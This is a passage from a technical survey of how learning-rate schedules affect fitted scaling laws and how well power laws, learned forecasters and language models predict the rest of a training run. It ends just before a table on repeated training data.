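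Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, report that Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule for the disagreement between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues had not matched their cosine schedule to each amount of data, and it reached zero only after about 131 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the best run for each compute budget used at most 10 billion tokens, by which point such a schedule has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 per cent.

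Porian and colleagues tested the explanation with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced a result close to Kaplan's and then changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives the exponents for one of their two data sets, and the results for the other were similar.

| Method | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
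| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match cosine decay to each budget | 0.57 |
| Return to a constant rate, but tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.50 |

Matching the decay to the budget changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the exponent in the last row agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' without any decay. The other changes mattered much more. For example, the original warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained in total. Those models needed extra data to get past the warm-up, which made the best amount of data appear to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

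Hoffmann and colleagues were still right that a mismatched schedule raises the loss. Porian and colleagues also found that cosine decay lowered it substantially, including at their largest scales. The exponent barely moved, probably because it depends on which model size does best at a given budget, and a benefit shared by all sizes does not change which size that is. However, an exponent fitted to a curve of loss against budget changes whenever the schedule helps long and short runs unequally.

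### What HyperbolicLR's slope measures

Kim's steepest slope comes from a schedule that does exactly that. HyperbolicLR sets the learning rate at epoch n to

η(n) = η₀ + (η₀ − η_inf)(h(n) − h(0))

with

h(n) = √( ((N − n)/U) × (2 − (N + n)/U) )

Here η₀ is the starting rate, η_inf is a lower bound on the rate, N is the planned length and U is the greatest length that the schedule allows. At the last epoch h(n) is zero, so the rate ends at

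η₀ − (η₀ − η_inf) √( (N/U)(2 − N/U) )

Kim's settings for the LSTM, the time-series network, were η₀ = 0.00244, η_inf = 0.00000599 and U = 200. The next table shows the final rate as a share of the starting rate for this schedule and four others. In these calculations, N is the number of epochs. Kim subtracts one, which barely changes the results.

| Schedule on the LSTM | 50 epochs | 100 epochs | 150 epochs | 200 epochs | Fitted B |
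|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperbolicLR | 34% | 14% | 3.4% | 0.25% | −2.87 |
| ExpHyperbolicLR | 1.9% | 0.55% | 0.30% | 0.25% | −1.34 |
| CosineAnnealingLR | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | −0.97 |
| ExponentialLR | 4.3% | 0.19% | 0.008% | 0.0004% | −0.50 |
| Constant rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.49 |

Under HyperbolicLR, the 50-epoch run ends with the learning rate still at a third of its starting value, while the 200-epoch run ends at a rate about 140 times lower than that. The exponent of −2.87 therefore reflects both four times as much training and much deeper decay. If the final loss were proportional to the final rate, as in the one-parameter model once only noise is left, the same four-point fit would give an exponent of about −3.25. The change in decay is large enough to produce a slope this steep, but R² would then be only 0.83, compared with the 0.98 that Kim found.

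The comparison with ExpHyperbolicLR supports this reading. On this network, ExpHyperbolicLR and HyperbolicLR have the same starting rate, lower bound and U, and reach the same rate at 200 epochs. But ExpHyperbolicLR is already down to 1.9 per cent of the starting rate at 50 epochs, and its slope is less than half as steep as HyperbolicLR's. On TraONet, where the fits are tighter, the polynomial and cosine schedules decay almost fully at every run length and have slopes of −1.42 and −1.56. HyperbolicLR's final rate falls from 40 per cent of the starting rate in a 50-epoch run to 2.7 per cent in a 200-epoch run, and its slope is −2.26.

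Under ExponentialLR, the final learning rate is about 12,000 times lower after 200 epochs than after 50, yet B is only −0.50, probably because the steps become too small to make progress. The sum of the learning rates over a run roughly measures how far the parameters can move, and ExponentialLR reaches about 96 per cent of its maximum possible sum in the first 50 epochs. Under HyperbolicLR, the sum for a 200-epoch run is only 2.6 times the sum for a 50-epoch run, despite four times as many epochs, so even the "longer training" part of the slope is smaller than the epoch counts suggest.

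This account is plausible but untested. The schedules differ in shape as well as in final rate, and on most networks they also had different starting rates. A direct test would set U equal to the planned length in every run. Each run would then lower the rate in a straight line to the same final value, and the slope would no longer include a change in how far the rate decays. But this would defeat the purpose of HyperbolicLR, which is to keep the start of training nearly the same whatever the planned length. If two runs of different lengths follow nearly the same falling rate, the shorter one has to stop at a higher rate.

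The formula also limits how far anyone can extrapolate. It requires U to be at least N, so a run with U = 200 cannot last 400 epochs. Training for 400 epochs would require a larger U, which slows the decay and changes the earlier part of the run too. Any part of the slope that comes from deeper decay also ends at U, where the learning rate reaches its lower bound.

### Formulas that include the schedule

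If the schedule affects the loss, the obvious remedy is to put it in the formula. Tissue and colleagues do this with one extra term. With E for the floor, their annealing law is

L = E + a S₁^(−α) − c S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates up to the current step, which replaces the number of steps. S₂ measures how much the rate has fallen and for how long:

S₂ = Σ mᵢ, where mᵢ = λmᵢ₋₁ + (ηᵢ₋₁ − ηᵢ)

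The factor λ, set at 0.999, spreads the effect of each cut in the learning rate over roughly the next thousand steps. It accounts for a delay in the loss's response. When the learning rate was lowered and then raised again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise.

They fitted the law to two runs of a language model with 594 million parameters, one at a constant rate and one with cosine decay, each lasting 20,000 steps. The result was

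L = 2.628 + 0.429 S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 S₂

The fit to two runs predicted the loss in 60,000-step runs under other schedules with a mean error of about 0.2 per cent. One of those schedules raised the learning rate again several times, which neither of the fitted runs had done.

With these constants, decaying the learning rate slowly and completely from its peak of 0.0002 brings S₂ to about 0.2 and lowers the loss by about 0.08, compared with about 0.06 from doubling a constant-rate run from 20,000 to 40,000 steps.

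The law implies an exception to the rule about halfway checkpoints. A cosine run planned for 100,000 steps should end at a loss of 2.667, better than the 2.680 at the midpoint of a 200,000-step run. But a run planned for 30,000 steps should end at 2.781, slightly worse than the 2.768 at the midpoint of a 60,000-step run. The shorter run lowers its learning rate earlier, so its parameters move less, and in a short run with a low peak rate this can raise the loss more than the decay reduces it. These losses are calculated from the fitted law, not measured.

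Luo and colleagues' Multi-Power Law treats the decay in more detail. In similar notation it is

L = E + a (S₁ + S_w)^(−α) − D

D = b Σ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) × [1 − (1 + C ηₖ^(−γ) Sₖ)^(−β)]

S_w is the sum of the learning rates during warm-up, and S₁ is the sum since then. The terms before D approximate the loss of a run that had the same total of rates but stayed at the peak rate. D is the extra reduction in loss from lowering the rate. Each cut adds a term to D proportional to its size, ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ. Sₖ is the sum of the rates since that cut. The expression in square brackets starts near 0 and approaches 1 as training continues, and the factor ηₖ^(−γ) lets the speed of this rise depend on the new rate. The law has seven constants to fit: E, a, b, C, α, β and γ.

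The form of the brackets comes from experiments with a single sudden cut in the learning rate. In one, Luo and colleagues trained for 8,000 steps at a rate of 0.0003 and then continued at 0.00009. They compared the loss with that of a constant-rate run at points where both runs had the same sum of learning rates. The gap grew from zero to about 0.09 and levelled off. A power law matched the slow final approach better than the exponential that the annealing law implies for such a cut.

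To test the law, they fitted it to three runs at each of three model sizes: a 24,000-step constant-rate run, a 24,000-step cosine run, and a 16,000-step run with one sudden cut in the learning rate. They then predicted the loss curves of constant-rate and cosine runs three times as long, and of runs with schedules not used in the fit. The table compares these prediction errors with those of the annealing law.

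| Parameters | Mean error, Multi-Power Law | Mean error, annealing law | Worst error, Multi-Power Law | Worst error, annealing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.12% | 0.14% | 0.40% | 0.47% |
| 100 million | 0.13% | 0.22% | 0.58% | 0.94% |
| 400 million | 0.19% | 0.25% | 0.70% | 1.00% |

Expressing the errors as percentages makes these forecasts look a little better than they are, because a language model's loss changes by only a few per cent late in training. In absolute terms, the Multi-Power Law's mean errors were between 0.004 and 0.005. That is about four or five times the standard deviation between random seeds, which Luo and colleagues measured on the smallest model. It is still small compared with the 0.09 by which cutting the learning rate can reduce the loss.

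Luo and colleagues also used their law to design a schedule, by searching for the sequence of learning rates with the lowest predicted final loss. The resulting schedule held the rate constant and then lowered it almost to zero. Training with it gave a final loss more than 0.02 lower than cosine decay did. This is stronger evidence for the law than a close fit, because such a search tends to find schedules for which an inaccurate formula predicts too low a loss. They show that the same search with the annealing law leads to a degenerate schedule.

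The Multi-Power Law was somewhat less accurate at higher peak learning rates and showed small deviations in long runs. Luo and colleagues also assume that every step uses new data, so the formula has no term for overfitting. Kim's networks saw the same examples up to 200 times, and these tests don't show that either law would hold for them.

Researchers can also use such a law to check whether a comparison made at a constant learning rate still holds when the rate decays. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) added Tissue and colleagues' annealing term to a law fitted at a constant rate, to compare models that combine images and text early with models that combine them late. Decay narrowed the gap in loss between the two designs but did not change the paper's conclusion about the trade-off between them.

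### Curves that coincide across model sizes

A forecaster can also use the shape of a smaller model's curve instead of a formula. Bergsma and colleagues divide the training loss at each point by the final loss and plot the result against the fraction of the run completed. They find that, under the right conditions, the resulting curves for small and large models nearly coincide, which they call collapse.

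This requires the runs to share the same schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter and the same AdamW timescale. AdamW is a widely used optimizer that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, at a rate called weight decay. The parameters therefore behave like a running average of recent updates, and the timescale is the length of that average as a fraction of the run:

τ = 1 / (ηwT)

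where w is the weight decay and T is the number of steps. A longer average suppresses more noise but makes early progress slower, so changing τ alters the shape of the curve.

With these three quantities matched, curves roughly coincided for models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, a thousandfold range in compute. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not coincide, because the models differ in both tokens per parameter and timescale.

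Bergsma and colleagues used collapse to stop tuning runs early. They trained the large model for part of its run, then estimated its final loss by finding the value that best aligned its partial curve with the normalized curve from small models. In a search for the best weight decay, this picked a nearly optimal setting after 30 per cent of training for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and after 10 per cent for one with 3.3 billion. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss so far worked for the larger model but failed for the smaller one. That method can fail because different weight decays give different timescales, so their curves can cross.

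A reference curve can also reveal faults. The loss of one model with 1.8 billion parameters did not visibly rise until after 90 per cent of training, but comparison with a smaller model showed that the problem had begun at about 60 per cent. The cause was a numerical error in the code that computed the loss.

The success of these forecasts is not evidence for a plain power law, because the borrowed curve already contains the drop caused by the falling learning rate. When Bergsma and colleagues wrote a formula for that curve, they needed a power law in the fraction of training plus a separate term for the learning rate. The method also forecasts training loss, which can diverge from validation loss. In the study's longest runs relative to model size, the larger models' training loss fell below the reference curve towards the end, while their validation loss stayed in line with expectations.

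### Forecasts from constant-rate runs

A power law with a floor should fit best when the learning rate is constant, because there is no decay to affect the loss. Zhou, Xing and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2 billion parameters in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (January 2026). At each of four learning rates, they fitted the formula to validation loss against the number of training tokens, up to 120 billion, then continued training to about 200 billion and compared the results with the fitted curve.

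At three of the rates, the predicted loss at 200 billion tokens was close to the measured loss. At the lowest rate, 0.00008, the prediction was too low because the fitted curve kept falling steeply while the real one flattened. Zhou and colleagues explain that this rate was too small for the model, which changed so slowly that its loss showed no clear sign of levelling off after 120 billion tokens. Measured by the sum of learning rates, those 120 billion tokens were equivalent to only 32 billion at a rate of 0.0003. The fit therefore had little information about the floor, even though it used many points from a long run.

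Zhou and colleagues repeated the exercise on a model with 4 billion parameters, again fitting data up to 120 billion tokens but forecasting to 500 billion. The predicted loss was 2.066 and the measured loss was 2.070. This is a good result at more than four times the length of the data, but it comes from a single run and applies only to the constant-rate stage. They later lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its value and switched to higher-quality data, and the fitted curve has no term for either change.

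Even a constant-rate run usually begins with a warm-up, whose length can affect the loss long after it ends. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) compared two successful runs that differed only in warm-up length. The run with the longer warm-up started behind but overtook the other after both warm-ups had ended. In their best runs of 128,000 steps, the warm-up took up 23 to 39 per cent of training, far more than the 1,000 steps or so that might seem sufficient.

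A developer who chooses the warm-up on short runs may therefore pick one that is too short for a long run, and would not be able to see this from the curve fitted to the short runs. Topollai and Choromanska instead fitted a law with terms for both warm-up length and training length. They fitted it to the first 32,000 steps and used it to choose warm-ups for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. On average, the loss with these warm-ups was about 0.002 higher than with the best warm-up they tested, compared with about 0.013 higher for fixed rules such as warming up for 10 per cent of the run.

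## Does the early part of a run predict its end?

The first fifth of a training curve is often enough for a useful forecast of the rest, but other methods forecast better from it than a fitted power law does. In a recent test on 682 real runs, a power law with a floor cut the typical error on loss curves by a little under half, compared with assuming that the loss would stop changing. On reinforcement-learning rewards, it was hardly better than assuming no change.

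### The task and the skill score

A forecaster sees the beginning of one run and predicts the metric at later points, up to the planned end. An error of 0.02 is excellent if the loss still has 0.5 to fall and poor if it has 0.01 to fall, so raw errors from different runs are hard to compare. The skill score compares the forecast with the last-value baseline, which assumes no further change:

S = 1 − (forecast's mean absolute error) / (baseline's mean absolute error)

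A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

For example, suppose a 200-epoch run follows the earlier curve y = 0.10 + 1.6 x^−0.5. An analyst sees the first 40 epochs and draws a plain power law through the losses at epochs 10 and 40.

| Epoch | True loss | Power-law forecast | Error | Last value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
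| 80 | 0.279 | 0.269 | 0.009 | 0.353 | 0.074 |
| 120 | 0.246 | 0.230 | 0.016 | 0.353 | 0.107 |
| 160 | 0.226 | 0.206 | 0.021 | 0.353 | 0.126 |
| 200 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.353 | 0.140 |

The formula's mean error is 0.018 and the baseline's is 0.112, so the skill is 1 − 0.018/0.112 = 0.84. The score is high, even though the formula has no floor and its forecast for the final epoch is 12 per cent too low, because the loss still had a long way to fall after epoch 40, which made the baseline easy to beat. If the run lasted 2,000 epochs and the analyst used the losses at epochs 100 and 400, the skill would be only 0.63, because the curve is flatter there.

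*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages over many runs by taking the geometric mean of the error ratios and subtracting it from 1. For example, if a forecaster's error is a quarter of the baseline's on one run and one and a half times the baseline's on another, the geometric mean of 0.25 and 1.5 is 0.61, so the skill is 0.39. A forecaster that halves the baseline's error on one run and doubles it on another has a skill of 0. Curve fits score better this way than with an ordinary average, because a few very bad forecasts count for less. In Nguyen's comparison, such forecasts were enough to put the last-value baseline ahead of a power law.

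### From weighted curves to trained networks

In 2015, Domhan and colleagues published an early automatic method for predicting how a neural network's training run will end. It models the training curve as a weighted sum of eleven formulas. The program draws many sets of weights and constants at random, favouring those that match the observed epochs. Each set gives a possible curve, and the spread of the curves shows how uncertain the forecast is. The program stops a run if it estimates that the run has less than a 5 per cent chance of beating the best result so far. Domhan and colleagues reported that this made the search for good training settings about twice as fast.

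That method treats every run separately. Kadra, Janowski and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Hyperparameter Optimization*, used neural networks to supply the constants of a power law. Each network takes a run's settings, such as its learning rate, and outputs α, β and γ in

y = α + β x^−γ

The networks learn from all the partial curves collected so far in a search, so they can use runs with similar settings to forecast one that has barely started. Separately trained networks predict somewhat different curves, and the spread among those curves indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The method still assumes that every curve follows a power law.

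In 2023, Adriaensen, Rakotoarison and colleagues published LC-PFN, a network that predicts the rest of a training curve without fitting a formula to it. They generated millions of artificial curves from formulas like those of Domhan and colleagues, hid the later part of each, and trained the network to predict it. Given the start of a real curve, the network returns a range of forecasts in one step. They found this more accurate than drawing random sets of constants, and more than 10,000 times faster.

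LC-PFN's forecasts depend on how closely its artificial curves resemble real ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that the artificial curves level off over a number of epochs, while the loss of a large language model is usually plotted over tokens.

### A test on 682 real runs

Zhao and colleagues tested these ideas on public training runs of language models. They used 150 runs each of pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning, plus 232 runs from individual developers and organizations on the Hugging Face Hub, a website for sharing models. For each loss curve, forecasters received the first 20 per cent of the run as ten averages, each covering 2 per cent of the planned length. They then predicted the loss at every 10 per cent from 30 to 100 per cent.

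The power law in the comparison was a + b x^−c, with b at least zero and c between 0.01 and 5. The program fitted it by least squares in the original units, starting from four guesses for c. Its constant a sets a floor, which Kim's formula lacks, so the comparison does not show how well Kim's formula would have done.

The general-purpose language models in the comparison had not been trained for the task. They received either the curve alone or the "full context", which added the run's settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts of its code.

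| Forecaster | Skill on loss curves | Skill on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Weighted average of power-law, exponential and logarithmic fits | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Chronos-2, a general time-series model | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| TimesFM-2.5, a general time-series model | −0.46 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full context | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5, full context | 0.65 | 0.43 |
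| Claude Opus 5, curve alone | 0.71 | 0.33 |

The power law's 95 per cent interval on loss curves is 0.38 to 0.49, so it predicts clearly better than the last value and clearly worse than LC-PFN. Averaging it with other formulas did not help, so LC-PFN's advantage must come from something other than combining several shapes, perhaps from having learned which values of the constants are plausible. That would help because ten averages from the first fifth of a run only loosely constrain a formula with three constants.

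GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 against LC-PFN's 0.62, a difference within the margin of error. Claude Opus 5, when given the curve alone, was the only language-model entry that clearly beat LC-PFN. Its skill on fine-tuning runs was lower when it was given the full context, so for smooth loss curves, most of the usable information is in the curve's shape.

The averages combine runs with very different results. In the quarter of loss runs where LC-PFN did best, its error was 2 to 30 per cent of the baseline's, and it beat the two leading language models. In its worst quarter, its error was 59 to 207 per cent of the baseline's. Warm-up was one cause of larger errors. When it took up at least half of the visible part of a pretraining run, LC-PFN's error was 44 per cent of the baseline's, compared with 32 per cent for runs whose learning rate was gradually falling.

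LC-PFN's skill fell to 0.07 on runs from the Hugging Face Hub, and Claude Opus 5's fell to 0.31. Much of the drop comes from developers recording the metric less often. These logs contained a median of 7 measurements in each 2 per cent of a run, compared with 59 in the other sets.

Zhao and colleagues checked this explanation by fitting the best smooth curve to each complete run, including its end. The remaining error was 23 per cent of the baseline's on Hub runs and 9 per cent on the others. When they thinned the others' denser logs to match the Hub logs and added similar noise, the remaining error rose almost to the Hub level. A developer who records the metric infrequently therefore loses accuracy that a better formula cannot restore.

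### Forecasting earlier, or waiting

Zhao and colleagues took 100 of the loss runs and varied how much of each curve a forecaster was given. They measured every error against the same reference, the last-value baseline at 20 per cent of the run.

| Share of run seen | Last value | LC-PFN | Claude Opus 5, full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.80 | −1.13 | 0.33 |
| 10% | −0.77 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
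| 50% | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

With only the first 5 per cent of the run, LC-PFN's errors were about twice as large as those from waiting until 20 per cent and assuming no further change, though waiting requires more training. With 10 per cent, LC-PFN was already slightly more accurate than waiting, and Claude Opus 5 was much more accurate.

Early forecasts look worse against a fixed reference than on the usual skill score, which compares each forecast with simply assuming that the last observed value will not change. That assumption is a very poor forecast early in a run, so a high skill score can go with large errors. On the usual score, LC-PFN's skill is roughly 0.24 at 5 per cent of the run, 0.54 at 10 per cent and 0.48 at 20 per cent, while Claude Opus 5's is about 0.76, 0.72 and 0.62.

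### Learning from earlier runs

Developers often train many similar models, and their earlier curves can be more useful than any formula. Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. From past runs, they estimate the average curve m and the covariance k between every pair of epochs, which measures how strongly being above average at one epoch goes with being above average at another. Ignoring noise, a single observation y(s) at epoch s gives this forecast for epoch t:

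m(t) + (k(t, s) / k(s, s)) × (y(s) − m(s))

Suppose that past runs averaged 80 per cent accuracy at epoch 10 and 88 per cent at epoch 50, and that on average half of an early lead lasted until the end. The epoch 50 forecast for a new run with 84 per cent at epoch 10 is then 88 + 0.5 × 4 = 90 per cent. If there are more observations, the method combines them using the same covariances. It does not assume that the curve follows a power law.

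Lin and colleagues tested their method on LCBench, a collection of neural-network training curves from 35 data sets, with 2,000 combinations of settings for each and 50 epochs per run. They forecast 1,000 curves per data set and used the others as history, cutting 40 per cent of the history curves short to imitate runs that a developer had stopped early. Their method forecast more accurately than power-law extrapolation, LC-PFN and using the last observed value as the forecast, and its stated uncertainty matched the results better. The advantage was greatest when only a small part of the curve was visible.

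The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it could use about 1,000 curves from networks trained on the same data set, while its competitors had only the new curve. The result is best read as evidence for keeping old training logs. The method did better when it had more old curves and when a larger share of them were complete.

Zhao and colleagues found that predictions depend heavily on having closely related past runs. One simple method took the five past runs with the most similar beginnings and averaged what happened next. It scored 0.85 on loss curves when the collection included runs from the same sweep, a group of runs that differ only in settings such as the learning rate or model size. Without those runs it scored 0.57, below LC-PFN.

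Curves from other runs can improve a forecast even when those runs are not closely related to the new one. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs from outside the sweep, and its error fell by 39 per cent. FT-PFN, a model related to LC-PFN that can take several curves as input, did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol when given the same three runs. It had scored only 0.29 in the main comparison, where it had the new curve alone. The choice of forecaster mattered much less when good related runs were available.

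### Runs that fail

All these skill scores exclude runs that broke down. Zhao and colleagues separately tested 100 runs with failures such as a collapse of the reward or a jump in the loss that never reversed, matching each with two healthy runs. They measured how often a method gave a failing run a higher risk than a healthy one, where chance would give 50 per cent. At a point 2 per cent of the planned run before the failure, the best language models scored 73 to 74 per cent. At 10 per cent before the failure, the language models scored between 57 and 67 per cent.

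LC-PFN scored 45 to 48 per cent, no better than guessing. This is not surprising for a network trained on smooth, saturating curves. A fitted power law has the same limitation, because it can only continue the trend, which may look normal before a sudden failure.

Zhao and colleagues also tested monitors that could raise an alarm at several points during a run, allowing one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best general monitor, a classifier using statistics of the curve, caught 41 per cent of the failures. A simple threshold on one logged quantity caught 51 per cent, but that quantity had been used to define 38 of the 100 failures. Anyone using a curve fit to plan a run therefore needs a separate estimate of the chance that the run will fail.

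### Reward curves

In reinforcement learning, the plotted metric is often the average reward or the share of problems solved. Noise in the visible part of such a curve can be as large as the trend, which makes the last visible value a strong forecast. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the power law had a skill of 0.04, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.14, so it may have no skill on rewards. An exponential fit scored 0.14, about the same as LC-PFN.

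Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the best forecasters of fine-tuning losses, but it scored −0.15 on rewards because it kept predicting improvement that did not happen. About half of its forecasts went outside the range of values that the run ever reached. A power law without a ceiling has the same optimistic bias because it always predicts further improvement.

Researchers often fit rewards with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used

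R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of problems solved after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the starting level and A is the ceiling. At C = C_mid the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. Training looped over the same set of mathematics problems, so more compute meant more epochs. Every 100 steps, they measured R on 1,000 held-out problems with 16 attempts at each.

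"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" uses a sigmoid rather than a power law with a ceiling, R = A − D/C^B, partly because the power law has no lower limit at small amounts of compute. Fitting it therefore requires discarding early points, and reinforcement-learning runs have few to spare. The power-law fits were also unstable. In the paper's longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), the true curve levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 1.0, and one that started at 5,000 put it at 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 with either starting point.

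The two formulas are nearly the same late in training, as Khatri and colleagues also show. The next table gives the share of the total gain that each formula predicts, using the B of 1.7 that Khatri and colleagues fitted and the same ceiling for both.

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Sigmoid | Power law with matching constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | −225% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 76% | 69% |
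| 4 | 91% | 91% |
| 8 | 97% | 97% |

To follow the gentler bend in the middle, a power law needs a smaller exponent and a higher ceiling, which probably explains the estimate of 1.0. The power law recovered the right ceiling when it was fitted only to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, but by then the run has used much of its compute. The sigmoid fit could not have returned 1.0, because the search for its ceiling covered only values from 0.45 to 0.80, but its estimate was well inside those limits.

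In further tests, the sigmoid's forecasts stayed close to the later results. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to many runs up to 8,000 GPU-hours and continued the runs to 16,000. They also extended a fit for a larger model from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Three repeats of one training method gave ceilings within about 0.015 of each other. The learning rate was constant after a short warm-up, so there was no late decay to distort the fits.

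These tests favour stable training methods. The initial method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, which the formula could not have predicted. Doubling the compute is also a fairly short extrapolation for a curve that is levelling off, so using the last measured value as the prediction might work well too.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau often appears too late for most training budgets to reach. It compared the sigmoid with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, the same kind of law that Shen and colleagues fitted to chess puzzles. Both fits had an average R² above 0.99 within the fitted range. Forecasts up to twice the compute were reliable for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning, where training was noisier, and this difference was not visible in the R² values.

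A plain power law has had some success in reinforcement learning when the metric is the share of problems a model gets wrong. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. They fitted this share, which they call "test loss", as a power of compute, with R² above 0.99. They also report that curves fitted to the early steps of training matched the later steps.

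Their clearest forecasting test, which used the first 30 per cent of each run, relied on a different formula, however:

L = c + λ / (1 + (D/D₀)^β)

Here D is the amount of training data processed, λ is the most that training can reduce the loss, and c is the loss that remains for a given model. This is another S-shaped curve. On log-log axes it is shallow at first, steepest in the middle and shallow again at the end, so a plain power law describes only part of it.

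Tan and colleagues found that the fitted curves closely matched the later 70 per cent of training. They report an R² of 0.995 for each of five model sizes but do not state whether it covers only the later steps. They also do not compare the forecasts with a baseline that assumes the loss stays at its value 30 per cent of the way through the run. That comparison could matter because the baseline would already have a fairly small error. Under the power law in their main analysis, the loss of the 7-billion-parameter base model falls by only about 5 per cent between that point and the end of the run, and that of the largest base model by about 13 per cent.

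### Ranking runs

Developers often want to know which of several runs will end best rather than what the final loss will be. An error shared by all the runs does not affect their order, so a poor forecast of the values can still produce a good ranking. Zhao and colleagues found an example when they gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the settings and description of each run, without any of its curve. In one test, the model's errors were 32 per cent larger than those from using the last value at 20 per cent of the run as the forecast. But in a similar test, its predicted final losses had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.82 with the real ones, depending on the source, where 1 would mean an identical order.

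Small errors in the forecast values can also put two close runs in the wrong order. Across the language models that Zhao and colleagues compared, the correlation between skill and the training saved by using the forecasts to choose runs was only 0.23.

The simplest way to rank candidates, which needs no curve fitting, is to train each one for the same number of epochs and keep the one with the best result so far. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Early Discarding after One Epoch in Neural Network Hyperparameter Optimization* (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) compared this rule with more elaborate ones, including curve extrapolation and successive halving, which repeatedly drops the worst half of the candidates. The elaborate methods offered little or no advantage over stopping after a fixed number of epochs, and the best number depended mainly on how much computing power was available.

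Comparing runs early shows which will end up best as long as their curves do not cross later, or cross only between runs that end up almost equally good. This is most likely to hold when all the runs share a schedule and a planned length, because a late fall in the learning rate then affects them in similar ways. It also helps if some settings are bad enough to fall behind at once.

A fit is useful when the early leader is improving more slowly than other runs. Suppose one run's loss follows x^−0.3 and another's follows 1.5 x^−0.4. At epoch 40, the first run leads with a loss of 0.331 against 0.343. The curves cross at about epoch 58, and by epoch 200 the second run leads with 0.180 against 0.204. Choosing the leader at epoch 40 would pick the wrong run. To avoid this mistake, a fit would have to detect a difference of 0.1 between the exponents from the first 40 epochs alone, which noise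 could easily prevent.

Khatri and colleagues found crossings of this kind in reinforcement learning. Runs with larger batches or a higher limit on answer length started more slowly but reached a higher ceiling. Anyone comparing the runs at a fixed early point would have chosen the wrong settings in both cases. Khatri and colleagues treat two fitted ceilings as different only if they are more than about 0.02 apart.

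Some changes don't affect the early part of a training curve, so no fit to that part can predict their effect. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the first 20 per cent of the run. Choosing the early leader identified the better run in 46 per cent of 36 pairs, about the same as guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which were given a description of the change, were right about all 36.

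They also replayed ten groups of pretraining runs, stopping all but the most promising after 20 per cent of training. When only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first was continued, the average gap between its final loss and the best in the group was less than 1 per cent of the range between best and worst. Getting equally close by continuing the runs leading at that point would have meant keeping a quarter of the runs in one set of groups and half in the other. The forecasts therefore saved 34 and 43 per cent, respectively, of the training that this simpler rule needed. On the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning groups, the forecasts were no better than the simpler rule.

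## Does a fit over epochs predict the effect of more data or a larger model?

A curve over epochs shows what one model gains from seeing the same examples again. It doesn't measure the effect of new examples or extra parameters, because the data set and the model size stay fixed during the run. In image classification, researchers have found a link between the shape of training curves and the benefit of more data, but measuring that link requires training on data sets of many sizes.

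### What repetition changes

Let D be the number of distinct training examples and T the total number processed, counting repeats, so that T/D is the number of epochs. During a run, only T grows. Most scaling-law studies of language models use each piece of text once, so T equals D. Their exponent for data therefore combines the benefit of more training steps with the benefit of more varied examples, whereas a curve over epochs reflects only the benefit of more steps.

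Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much less a repeated example is worth. They trained more than 400 language models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, which has one term for model size and one for data, and replaced the amount of data with an "effective" amount. If each repetition is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, the effective amount after r repetitions (one fewer than the number of epochs) is approximately

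D′ = D [1 + R* (1 − e^(−r/R*))]

The fitted value of R* was about 15, which means that each repetition is worth about 6 per cent less than the previous one. D′ never exceeds 16 times D, however long training lasts.

Suppose a model's excess loss, the part above the floor, is proportional to the amount of fresh data to the power −0.5. The table compares training on fresh data with repeating the first batch, using R* = 15.

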